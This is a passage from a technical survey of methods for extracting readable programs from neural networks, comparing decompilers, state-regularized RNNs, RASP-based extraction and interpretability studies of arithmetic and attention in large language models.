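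One method for comparing two networks alters parts of each that don't affect its answers, then compares the altered copy's internal vectors with those of the original and of the other network. If the two networks run different programs, each should resemble its own altered copy more than the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the two networks, and a score near 0 means it nearly always can.

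Networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method can therefore distinguish programs whose answers are almost identical, although it separates similar programs less clearly. In principle, a researcher could compile an extracted program and use the method to compare the result with the original network. But this requires knowing which parts of the network can be changed safely, and Sun and Toneva made their 600 networks specifically to preserve known programs.

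### Decompilers that learn from examples

A compiler can produce any number of pairs of programs and weights, so researchers have trained neural networks to translate the weights back into code. In *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) generated and compiled hundreds of thousands of random RASP programs to train such a decompiler, which correctly predicted up to 73% of program tokens (elements of a line of code, such as the operation or one of its inputs). Langosco and colleagues (2023) also generated RASP code from compiled networks, according to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*.

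Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, report how often a decompiler got the whole program right. They trained it on about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, each paired with its compiled weights, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one test, the decompiler received the correct beginning of the program and predicted only the next token, while in the other it continued from its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

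| Result | Given the correct beginning | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 41% | 73% |

The decompiler did better on its own in two of the three rows, probably because it could stay consistent with its earlier choices. If it had written a different but equivalent first line, the correct second line might no longer fit.

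The share of correct tokens overstates the decompiler's success, because one wrong token can change what a whole program does. When the decompiler received the correct beginnings, about 85% of the programs had at least 90% of their tokens right, but only 41% computed the right function. Baker's 73% is a share of tokens, so it isn't comparable with the 73% of programs in the table.

On its own, the decompiler also produced many programs that computed the right function with different code. Its programs were equivalent to the originals 73% of the time but identical only 26% of the time. Some of these differences are harmless. In one case, the original program replaced negative numbers with zero, while the decompiled one took the absolute value. The variable could never be negative, so both operations gave the same result. Other programs may reach the right answer by a different method from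 the original's.

Because the networks come from a compiler, one can check a decompiled program by compiling it and comparing the resulting weights with those the decompiler received. If they match, the decompiled program describes the network as well as the original program does. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report this comparison, so the share of decompiled programs that describe the network's mechanism could be anywhere from 26% to 73%.

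The random programs are also repetitive. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, and about 5% had an exact duplicate. The test programs came from the same generator, so the decompiler's training data probably included some of them or similar programs.

These decompilers are still far from working on ordinary networks. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. Their best decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Even when the extracted program is correct, a person may need several minutes to work out what its 5 to 12 lines do.

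Baker designed two kinds of network that fall between compiled and trained ones. For the first, he compressed the compiled networks with a trained matrix, as described above. For the second, he trained networks from random weights to imitate the compiled ones. The second kind has dense weights and a known program, but it is trained to match the output of every block in the original. An ordinary network is not trained this way and may learn a different procedure.

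### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to constrain the network during training so that its program is easy to read afterwards. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for RNNs. They give the network a fixed number of learned vectors, called centroids, which play the role of states. At each step the network computes a vector u in the usual way, then compares it with every centroid s_i and forms a weighted average:

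α_i = exp(u · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u · s_j / τ), h = Σ_i α_i s_i

The result h is the new hidden vector. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to one centroid, and the network moves from state to state like a finite-state machine. Wang and Niepert prove this for networks such as GRUs, which have no memory besides the hidden vector. To extract the machine, they count transitions as in the earlier clustering methods but skip the clustering, because training has already produced the centroids.

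In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022) trained GRUs with 100 units and 50 centroids on the Tomita languages and recovered the smallest correct machine for languages 1 to 4 and 7. The networks used only as many centroids as the machine needed. They left out languages 5 and 6 because ordinary GRUs hadn't reached perfect training accuracy on them within an hour, so the five successes are all on languages that ordinary GRUs could already learn easily. In these experiments τ was 1, so the mathematical guarantee didn't strictly apply, but in the published example nearly all the weight still went to one centroid at each step.

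For nested brackets, the researchers used LSTMs, which also have a separate memory cell, and tried a version whose gates can read that cell directly. They trained the networks on about 22,000 strings of letters and brackets, with the brackets nested up to five deep. The table shows the error rates on test strings.

| Test strings | Ordinary LSTM | With centroids | With centroids and access to the memory cell |
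|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 to 10, length up to 100 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Depth 10 to 20, length up to 100 | 33.4% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| Depth 20, length up to 1,000 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Centroids alone made the network worse on shallow brackets and hardly helped on the longest strings. The big improvement came from combining them with access to the memory cell. The experiment didn't test that access without centroids, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. A similar experiment on palindromes tested all four combinations. With strings of up to 100 letters, the error rate was 31.2% for the ordinary LSTM, 28.4% with access alone, 28.0% with centroids alone, and 10.5% with both.

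The bracket network mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and kept the nesting depth in its memory cell. The states an extractor can read off are therefore only a small part of the program. To recover the rest, someone would still have to work out how the network updates the memory cell, and check that explanation as they would for any other network.

Wang, Lawrence and Niepert also measured how centroids affect accuracy on two practical tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, and recognising handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, read one at a time. All three networks in the table have gates that can read the memory cell.

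| Task | No centroids | Weighted average of centroids | One centroid chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10.3% errors | 9.2% errors | 11.1% errors |
| Handwritten digits | 1.5% errors | 0.8% errors | 4.1% errors |

The weighted average improved accuracy on both tasks, but it lets the network store information in the exact mixture of centroids, which a list of states would miss. Choosing a single centroid prevents this but makes the error rate on digits five times as high. Networks without a memory cell did even worse. With centroids, the error rate on digits was 13.6% for a GRU and 31.9% for a simple RNN, and neither finished learning in the same number of training epochs. These are the network types for which centroids are guaranteed to give a complete finite-state machine.

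Researchers have tried similar constraints on transformers. Friedman and colleagues (2023) built on Tracr to train networks that correspond to RASP-like programs, so the program comes from training instead of a human author. Zhang and colleagues also extract Python from a constrained transformer. Its fixed structure makes it much easier to read than an ordinary transformer but limits what it can learn. A program extracted from such a network shows only what the constrained network learned. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data may solve the task differently, as networks with learned and constant attention behaved differently on modular addition.

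## Which properties of a task make extraction succeed or fail?

No single property of a task reliably predicts whether researchers can extract a program from a network trained on it. Michaud and colleagues use MIPS to turn RNNs into Python, and Huang and colleagues translate transformers into D-RASP. The two methods give almost opposite results on the tasks they share.

| Task | RNN to Python | Transformer accuracy, lengths up to 50 | Transformer accuracy, lengths 101–150 | Transformer to D-RASP |
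|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Program | 93.9% | 63.2% | No program |
| Binary addition | Program | 50.0% | 0% | No program |
| Counting modulo 3 | Program | 68.1% | 2.3% | No program |
| Majority of two symbols | No correct program | 100% | 100% | Program |
| Balanced brackets | No correct program | 100% | 97.4–100% | Program for depths 2, 4 and 12, none for depth 3 |
| Is the length even? | No correct program | 100% | 100% | Program |

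Three of the rows pair similar but not identical tasks. For counting modulo 3, the RNN keeps a running sum and the transformer learns Tomita language 6. For even length, the RNN outputs the number of bits seen so far modulo 2 and the transformer learns (aa)\*. For brackets, only the transformer's task has a depth limit.

The transformers failed to learn parity, addition and counting modulo 3, so no extractor could have found a correct algorithm in them. The RNNs had learned majority, brackets and even length, but MIPS failed to turn what they had learned into code. Michaud and colleagues excluded tasks from their benchmark if the RNN hadn't learned them, so every RNN in the table had learned its task.

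### Differences between the two experiments

The RNNs and transformers receive different inputs and different amounts of feedback. On the string 1 0 1 1, the parity RNN trains on four answers, 1, 1, 0 and 1, which are the states of the two-state machine. The transformer reads the whole string and trains on one answer, given after a separator. When the task is adding two numbers, the RNN receives one pair of matching bits at a time, starting with the lowest, so it only has to store the carry. The transformer receives both numbers in one string and has to find the matching bits itself.

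More feedback wasn't enough on Tomita languages 5 and 6, though it might have helped the transformers. In both Tomita tasks, the network predicts after every symbol whether the string may end, which in language 6 depends on whether the remainder is 0. The best network for language 6 got only 68.1% of strings right at training lengths. The best one for language 5 fell from 98.9% at training lengths to 21.6% on the longest strings.

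The input lengths also differ. The RNNs work on lists of 10 or 20 items, while the transformers train on up to 50 symbols and are tested on up to 150. An RNN that is perfect on 10 bits might fail on 150, and a transformer might handle parity well if its inputs never exceeded 10 bits.

Michaud and colleagues look for the smallest network that solves a task, whereas Huang and colleagues keep the network that performs best on long inputs. A very small network may have to store two pieces of information in one hidden number. The majority network does this, so a larger network might have been easier to interpret.

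The standards for success also differ. A Python program must solve the task perfectly, but a D-RASP program needs to match its network on only 90% of inputs. The D-RASP program for sorting disagreed with an almost perfect network on 5% of inputs, so it would have failed the Python standard. Michaud and colleagues report that many of their failures were narrow, and some of those might have passed the 90% standard.

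### The number of states

The 17 formal languages on which Huang and colleagues trained transformers don't fit the idea that tasks needing more states are harder to extract. The numbers in brackets are the state counts of the smallest machine for each language, including any dead state.

| Result | Languages |
|---|---|
| Learned, program extracted | (aa)\* (2), Tomita 1 (2), Tomita 2 (3), {a,b}\*d{b,c}\* (3), D_2 (4), Tomita 7 (5), D_4 (6), aa\*bb\*cc\*dd\*ee\* (7), D_12 (14) |
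| Learned, no program extracted | {0,1,2}\*02\* (2), Tomita 4 (4), (aaaa)\* (4), D_3 (5), (abab)\* (5) |
| Below 90% on the longest strings | Tomita 6 (3), Tomita 5 (4), Tomita 3 (5) |

The languages from which a program was extracted need 5.1 states on average, while those that were learned but yielded no program need 4. A transformer doesn't step through states, so a 14-state language such as D_12 isn't necessarily hard for it. It handles D_12 much as it handles D_4, by comparing how often each bracket has occurred.

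The number of states matters more when the extraction method identifies the states themselves. In 2018, Wang and colleagues compared several types of RNN, extracting machines by clustering hidden vectors. Extraction succeeded much more often for language 1, which needs two states, than for language 2, which needs three, although each language accepts only one string of length 10. For simple RNNs, only about 10% of the machines extracted for language 2 were correct. Wang and colleagues note that language 2 also has more complicated transitions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra state.

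### Discrete and continuous memory

MIPS fails on the majority task, and Michaud and colleagues attribute this to networks storing fractions. The task itself doesn't require fractions, because a program can keep the difference between the two counts, which is an integer, and check whether it is above zero.

The networks for larger versions of the task also seem to store something other than plain counts. With three possible values, two differences between counts are enough to find the most frequent value, but the network has four hidden numbers. With four values, three differences are enough, but the network has 21 hidden numbers.

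D-RASP has no difficulty with fractions, so whether continuous memory is an obstacle depends on the target language.

MIPS also fails on tasks whose networks probably have discrete memory, such as the running maximum and even length, so continuous memory can't explain all its failures.

### A short program in the target language

An extractor can return only programs built from the operations it supports. A Python program can compute parity with one XOR per step, and a D-RASP program can compute majority with one average.

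Parity also seems to have a short RASP program, the one that recovers the number of ones from an average, but that program needs more precision as strings get longer. Huang and colleagues consider D-RASP programs that don't use positions and round every average or element-wise result down to a fixed number of binary digits. They prove that, under a condition on the numbers in the tables, these programs compute exactly the same functions as programs in C-RASP, a dialect that counts symbols and compares the counts.

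Rounding down to eight binary digits makes every result a multiple of 1/256. For majority, the program counts each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, then averages over the string. In a string of 1,001 bits, 500 ones give an average of −1/1001, which rounds down to −1/256, while 501 ones give +1/1001, which rounds down to 0. The program can still tell the two cases apart by checking whether the result is negative, and this works at any length.

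For parity, the string can contain from 0 to 1,001 ones, so there are 1,002 possible counts. The share of ones has only 257 possible values after rounding, so some odd and even counts round to the same value, and no later step can separate them. Rounding to more digits would only raise the string length at which this happens.

The lack of a short program that works at every length fits the transformers' failure on parity. But a task can have a short program and still resist extraction. Tomita language 4, which bans 000, is an example. Because the transformers receive only valid strings, they only have to rule out a 0 when the last two symbols were both 0. This takes six lines of D-RASP, written here by hand:

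```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=token, op=(A))
logits2 = project(inp=a1, op=(A))
logits3 = project(op=(b))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1+logits2+logits3)
```

The first two lines fetch the previous symbol. b gives 0, 1 and the end marker a starting score of 1.5 each, and table A subtracts 1 from the score for 0 whenever its input is a 0. The score for 0 is then 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether none, one or both of the last two symbols were 0. The network should allow a symbol when its score is positive. The trained network was perfect at every length tested, but the method extracted no program from it.

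Two more of the five languages where extraction failed have short programs that are easy to derive from programs extracted for other languages. Replacing the 4 in the D_4 program's depth test with a 3 gives a program for D_3. The program for (aa)\* checks whether a distance is even, and checking for a multiple of 4 instead would solve (aaaa)\*.

MIPS fails in the same way on the running maximum, which needs only one built-in Python function, because its formula search doesn't include that function. A short program helps only if the extractor can build it and the network computes its answers in a similar way. You can check the first condition from the task alone, but not the second.

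### The length-generalization conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that if a short RASP program solves a task at every length, a transformer trained on short inputs should stay correct on longer ones (length generalization). The intuition is that the short program uses the same few operations at any length, while a solution that fits only short inputs would probably need extra rules. If training favors simple solutions, it should favor the one that generalizes.

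*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* develops the idea further, using C-RASP. Huang and colleagues summarize its evidence as showing that transformers tend to generalize on tasks C-RASP can express. This evidence concerns which tasks have short programs and which networks generalize, but it doesn't show that the networks run those programs.

Predicting which networks an extractor can handle requires assuming the converse of the conjecture, that a network that generalizes probably does so by running a short program, which an extractor should be able to find. This doesn't follow from the conjecture itself, because a network might generalize by some longer procedure, or run a short program in a form the extractor can't recover.

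Huang and colleagues' networks partly support the reverse reading. The table combines their main results for algorithmic tasks and formal languages. A network counts as generalizing if it scored at least 90% at lengths 101 to 150.

| | Program extracted | No program |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized | 22 | 5 |
| Did not generalize | 0 | 21 |

Eleven of these 48 networks are checkpoints that Huang and colleagues saved while training two networks, so the 48 are not independent tests. When they retrained networks with different random seeds, extraction produced a program from at least three that did not generalize.

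Huang and colleagues' measure of success also explains some of the pattern, because it requires a program to match its network even at lengths where the network fails. When they compared outputs only at training lengths, they extracted programs from three of six networks that had failed to generalize.

All five exceptions in the top right cell are formal languages, such as Tomita 4 and D_3. They are consistent with the original conjecture because the networks did generalize. But they are evidence against the reverse reading, at least with the current extractor, which must first replace the division in layer normalization with a constant.

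The networks may contain short programs that the division only makes hard to extract. Huang and colleagues tested part of this idea by pruning the networks while keeping their original layer normalization. Most still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that their solutions were complicated in other ways too. But most of these networks had never generalized, so the result is weak evidence about the five exceptions.

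Length generalization matters less when the aim is to recover the language. For example, clustering recovered the Tomita 4 language from an RNN that failed on almost all long strings.

### Sensitivity to a single changed symbol

The sensitivity of a function on a given input is the number of positions where changing that one symbol changes the answer. For parity, it always equals the input length, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority, it is zero unless the vote is close. On random strings of 49 bits, the average sensitivity is 49 for parity and about 5.6 for majority.

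High sensitivity is a problem for a network that works by averaging. If attention spreads evenly over 50 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.02, and over 150 bits by less than 0.007. For parity, the later layers have to turn each of these changes into the opposite answer. As the number of ones rises from 0 to 50, the output must switch 50 times, and the averages at which it switches depend on the string length. Majority needs only one switch, at an average of one half for any length.

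Weights that compute parity in this way exist for any fixed range of lengths, but they are hard to find by training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input symbols occupy isolated points in weight space. A small change to the weights then ruins the solution, so training tends to produce less sensitive functions.

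An RNN avoids this difficulty because at each step it combines only the old parity with one new bit, and that function has four cases however long the string is. MIPS extracted this step as a single exclusive or, despite the task's high sensitivity.

Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure to learn. When a transformer copies a string made from two symbols, with repeats, each output symbol depends on just one input symbol, so each output has the lowest possible nonzero sensitivity. The best network still scored 0% on the longest strings, where the difficulty is finding the right position to copy from.

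The language (aa)\* has only one symbol, so strings of the same length are identical and the answer depends only on position. The answer alternates with every added symbol, much as parity alternates with every added 1. A transformer with a learned embedding for each position can learn separately which positions are odd and which are even. In ordinary parity, the answer depends on the number of 1s, and no embedding marks a symbol as "the 17th 1", so the transformer has to compute the count with attention.

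Huang and colleagues observe that many position operations in their programs are local, such as "the position just before", or periodic, such as "every second position". *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* makes the same assumption about how transformers use positions. Periodicity can explain why transformers learn (aa)\*, but not why extraction succeeds on it, because (aaaa)\* has the same structure and gave no program.

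Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee extraction either. In {0,1,2}\*02\*, whether a string may end depends only on its last symbol other than 2, so most changes to earlier symbols have no effect. The transformer learned this language, but the method still failed on it. In these experiments, sensitivity helps explain which tasks transformers learn, but not which of those tasks the method can extract a program for.

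### How close accepted and rejected strings lie

In their 2018 comparison, Wang and colleagues graded the Tomita languages by how hard it is to tell accepted strings from rejected ones, using two measures they call entropy and average edit distance.

For entropy, imagine all 2^N strings of length N in random order, with p of them accepted and r rejected. The expected number of places where the label changes from one string to the next is 2pr/2^N. The entropy is

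H = (1/N) log₂(2pr/2^N)

At length 8, language 1 accepts one string and rejects 255, so the expected number of changes is about 2 and the entropy is 0.12. Language 5 accepts half of the 256 strings, which gives 128 changes and an entropy of 0.88. The formula uses only the numbers of accepted and rejected strings, so it measures how balanced the two sets are in size and doesn't account for how similar the strings look.

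The edit distance of a string is the smallest number of symbol changes that switches it between accepted and rejected. Wang and colleagues average this separately over the accepted and the rejected strings, then take the mean of the two averages. In language 1 at length 8, the only accepted string is one change away from rejection. A rejected string needs one change for each 0 it contains, which is 4.02 on average, so the mean is 2.51. In language 5, changing any one symbol in a string of even length reverses its label, so the distance is 1.

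Wang and colleagues sort the languages into three groups by how the two measures behave as strings grow longer.

| Group | Language | Entropy, length 14 | Edit distance, length 8 | Edit distance, length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1 | 0.07 | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| Easiest | 2 | 0.07 | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| Easiest | 7 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 1.75 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
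| Hardest | 5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hardest | 6 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The groups describe very long strings, but the experiments used strings of at most 16 symbols. At length 8, language 7 hardly differs from languages 3 and 4 by either measure. It belongs with languages 1 and 2 only because the number of strings it accepts grows slowly.

To see whether the grading predicts extraction, Wang and colleagues trained five types of RNN, two of them in two versions. As in their 2017 study, they used clustering to extract 130 machines for each network and language. All the networks had reached 100% accuracy on their training strings.

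For the easiest and middle groups of languages, extraction produced some correct machines from every type of network, but for most types the success rate was rarely above 50% except on language 1. For languages 5 and 6, it produced correct machines only from the second-order RNN and the type that approximates its multiplication, and none from simple RNNs, LSTMs or GRUs.

Wang and colleagues also report that the average accuracy of the extracted machines fell as entropy rose, except for the two types with multiplication. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because average accuracy would tend to fall with entropy even if extraction worked equally badly on every language. A machine that rejects everything classifies almost all random strings correctly for languages 1 and 2, but only about half of the even-length strings for language 5. The success rate avoids this problem, and Wang and colleagues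 say its link with the grading is less clear.

Network size may also have contributed to the failures on languages 5 and 6. Networks for language 5 had about 30,100 parameters and those for language 6 about 10,500, compared with 1,220 for the others, and clustering may work differently in the larger hidden spaces. Perfect accuracy on the training strings also doesn't prove that the LSTMs and GRUs had learned the two languages in general, so it is hard to say whether learning or extraction failed.

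The later results for transformers follow the same order. The networks learned all three of the easiest languages, one of the two in the middle group, and neither of the two hardest. Extraction produced programs only for languages in the easiest group.

The transformers' training data contained no rejected strings, so the shared order can't come from confusing accepted strings with similar rejected ones during training. Sensitivity is a more likely reason. If every string is one change away from the opposite label, at least one symbol always matters, and in language 5 every symbol matters when the string's length is even.

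### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers have tried several networks and extractors on language 5, which allows a rough test of what makes extraction difficult. Clustering extracted no correct machine from Wang and colleagues' GRUs, but it did from their second-order RNNs, so the type of network matters. Weiss and colleagues used L\* to extract the correct machine from a GRU in under two seconds, so extraction from a GRU can succeed on this language. Clustering also worked on GRUs when the language was easier. These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, since the GRUs differed in size and training, but they suggest that the language alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

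The effect of the target language is harder to isolate. Extraction failed on the majority task with MIPS and succeeded with D-RASP as the target language, but the networks also differed. Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the two effects. They kept Python and many of the MIPS tasks and replaced the RNN with a constrained transformer, but their reported tasks don't include majority.

The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that extraction difficulty depends on the combination of task, architecture and target language. Calling parity easy to extract, or majority hard, has no clear meaning without specifying the architecture and target language.

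## Does success on small tasks say anything about larger models?

Success on small tasks supports some claims about larger models much better than others. There is good evidence that large language models contain a few of the algorithms found in small networks. There is much less evidence that extraction methods work on large models, because researchers have mostly tried them on single parts of these models. No evidence so far suggests that anyone could write a whole large model as a short program.

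Whether a large model uses the same procedure as a small network is partly independent of whether an extractor can find it. A large model might copy text the same way a small network does, even if no extractor can locate the procedure among its billions of weights.

### Copying and calendar arithmetic

The clearest example of an algorithm shared by small networks and language models is the induction head, a two-step lookup that Huang and colleagues extracted from small copying networks. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later contains "Ada" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. Several groups have found such heads in pretrained language models. Huang and colleagues consider them equivalent to their copying program, running inside a larger model. They take this as a sign that language models may contain other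 small programs, but they haven't tested their extraction method on a language model.

Modular addition also has a counterpart in larger models. Liao writes that research on circles in toy networks is "hardly useful" for understanding real language models unless the circles occur there too. He and his collaborators then looked for circles in Mistral and Llama 3, two language models with public weights, using questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Answering this requires addition modulo 7. They found circles for both inputs and for the answer, and similar questions about months gave circles as well.

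### Two accounts of ordinary addition

Language models also seem to use circles for ordinary sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, released in 2021, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

They found that the models represent each number by its position on four circles and along a line, a shape they call a generalized helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the circle with period 10 records the last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle, as this example shows in fractions of a full turn:

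| Period | 37 | 25 | Sum of the turns | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| 100 | 37/100 | 25/100 | 62/100 | 62/100 |

The circles can't tell 62 from 162, because all four periods divide 100. The line can.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number, such as 14 + 25. They replaced the internal vector for 14 with the one their formula gives for 37, and measured how much the score of 62 rose. They averaged this over 100 pairs of sums and report the best layer for each kind of replacement:

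| Replacement vector | Rise in the score of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The network's own vector for the number | 8.34 |
| Helix (circles and line) | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| The vector's nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in the number | 3.09 |

The helix preserved more of what the network needs than a general-purpose summary that also had nine dimensions. But it did worse than that summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the network probably stores something else about numbers too.

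Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts.

They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which they suspect multiplies sines and cosines. The clock and pizza algorithms differ at this step in small networks, so the evidence supports addition by rotation but doesn't show which of the two the model runs. They also warn that the clock may be one of several methods working together, and the sum's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

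Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they identified the attention heads and MLPs that matter, then replaced the output of every other part with its average. The remaining parts kept 96% of the model's performance by the paper's measure. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

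Each of these neurons seems to follow a simple rule. One becomes active on subtraction prompts with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such rules together can give the answer, even though no single one does. Suppose one rule favors 150 to 180, another 130 to 160, and a third numbers that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets support from all three.

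Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that activated each neuron with the prompts that various rules predicted would activate it, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", an unordered collection of rules, instead of a general algorithm or a memorized table.

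The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 follows a simple rule, but it could also be reading the circle with period 10. Both groups also find that a small share of neurons in the middle and late MLPs accounts for most of the computation. They disagree about whether the network first computes a representation of the sum that these neurons can read. Kantamneni and Tegmark have direct evidence for such a representation. In some layers of GPT-J, a nine-dimensional helix for the sum predicted the answer better than a 27-dimensional summary of the actual vectors.

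Extraction would produce very different programs under the two accounts. The helix program would fit on a page, with a gap where the network combines the two numbers. The heuristics program would list up to 3,200 rules for each operation, then return the number with the most support. Neither resembles the ripple-carry adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted from an RNN. These language models receive each number as a single token, so they have no separate digits to carry between. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B receives one digit at a time and must therefore do something more.

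### Following states and counting characters

Large models also have to do versions of the finite-state and counting tasks. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained or fine-tuned language models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. A finite-state machine would update the order after every swap. Some models learned to merge neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then merge those, so that eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight steps. Others first used parity (whether the number of swaps is odd or even) to rule out some possible orders.

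A finite-state machine extracted from such a model could give all the right answers without being faithful to the model's computation. The models were trained on this task, so the experiment shows what they can learn, not how a language model handles swaps in ordinary text.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) examines counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will end, so it must keep track of how many characters the line has so far. Because tokens vary in length, it can't just count tokens. The researchers found that the model stores the character count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions, and that attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width.

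This model's method is closer to the helix for numbers than to the averages in the programs extracted from small transformers. The kind of task is the same, but a target language built around averages would describe the method poorly.

### Extracting programs from parts of pretrained models

The researchers in these studies began with a guess about the algorithm and tested that guess, often over many experiments. An extractor would have to find the algorithm without being given a guess.

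The method of Huang and colleagues can't yet extract a program from a current language model. It requires absolute position embeddings like GPT-2's, which most newer models don't use, and a network that still works when a constant replaces the division in layer normalization. On the second requirement, Huang and colleagues cite an encouraging result from Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned pretrained models, up to the largest GPT-2, to work with this replacement with little loss in performance. Any program extracted this way would describe the fine-tuned copy, which may differ from the original.

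Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, aim for less and get further into real language models. They write a separate Python program for each attention head, which predicts from the text alone which tokens the head will attend to. They covered all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention weights.
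2. Give another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest weights and ask for a Python function that reproduces them.
3. Score the function, show the language model its best and worst cases, and ask for one revision.
4. Compare the results on new text and keep the better version.

The whole library cost about $150 in fees for the language model.

The score divides the overlap between the real and predicted weights by their combined extent. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.8 + 0 and the extent is 1 + 0.2, so the score is 67%. When Hayes and colleagues picked the best program in the library for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. A table in their appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. BERT, which can attend to later tokens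 as well as earlier ones, scored worst.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best-fitting program was one written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also suggests that writing a program for a particular head is unreliable, and that much of the success comes from searching a large library of common patterns, such as attending mainly to the first token, which many GPT-2 heads do.

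A good score doesn't show that a program captures anything the model needs, so Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-scoring heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16%. With programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% after they had replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads.

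Deleting the heads is a harder baseline for the programs to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The programs most closely matched heads whose removal had little effect on the model.

Question-answering tests show the same problem more clearly. Hayes and colleagues replaced 30% to 40% of the heads with programs without a significant loss of accuracy, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But in GPT-2, deleting the heads did about as little harm as replacing them until roughly half were gone, and in TinyLlama until a third were. For those two models, the tests can't distinguish a correct program from no program. The results for Llama-3B are better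 evidence, because the accuracy curves for replacement and deletion overlap less.

Even a perfect library of programs would replace only part of the model. The programs compute which positions an attention head attends to, but the learned weights still determine what information the head passes on, and the MLPs are unchanged. D-RASP programs, by contrast, cover every step from the input to the answer.

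### Language models trained with few connections

Another option is to train a language model that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task and studied what was left.

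One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The network solves it in three steps:

- An early MLP uses one neuron to detect any quotation mark and another to tell single marks from double ones.
- An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the current position.
- The output layer turns this signal into the matching mark.

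This is almost a RASP program already, with element-wise operations, a select and an aggregate.

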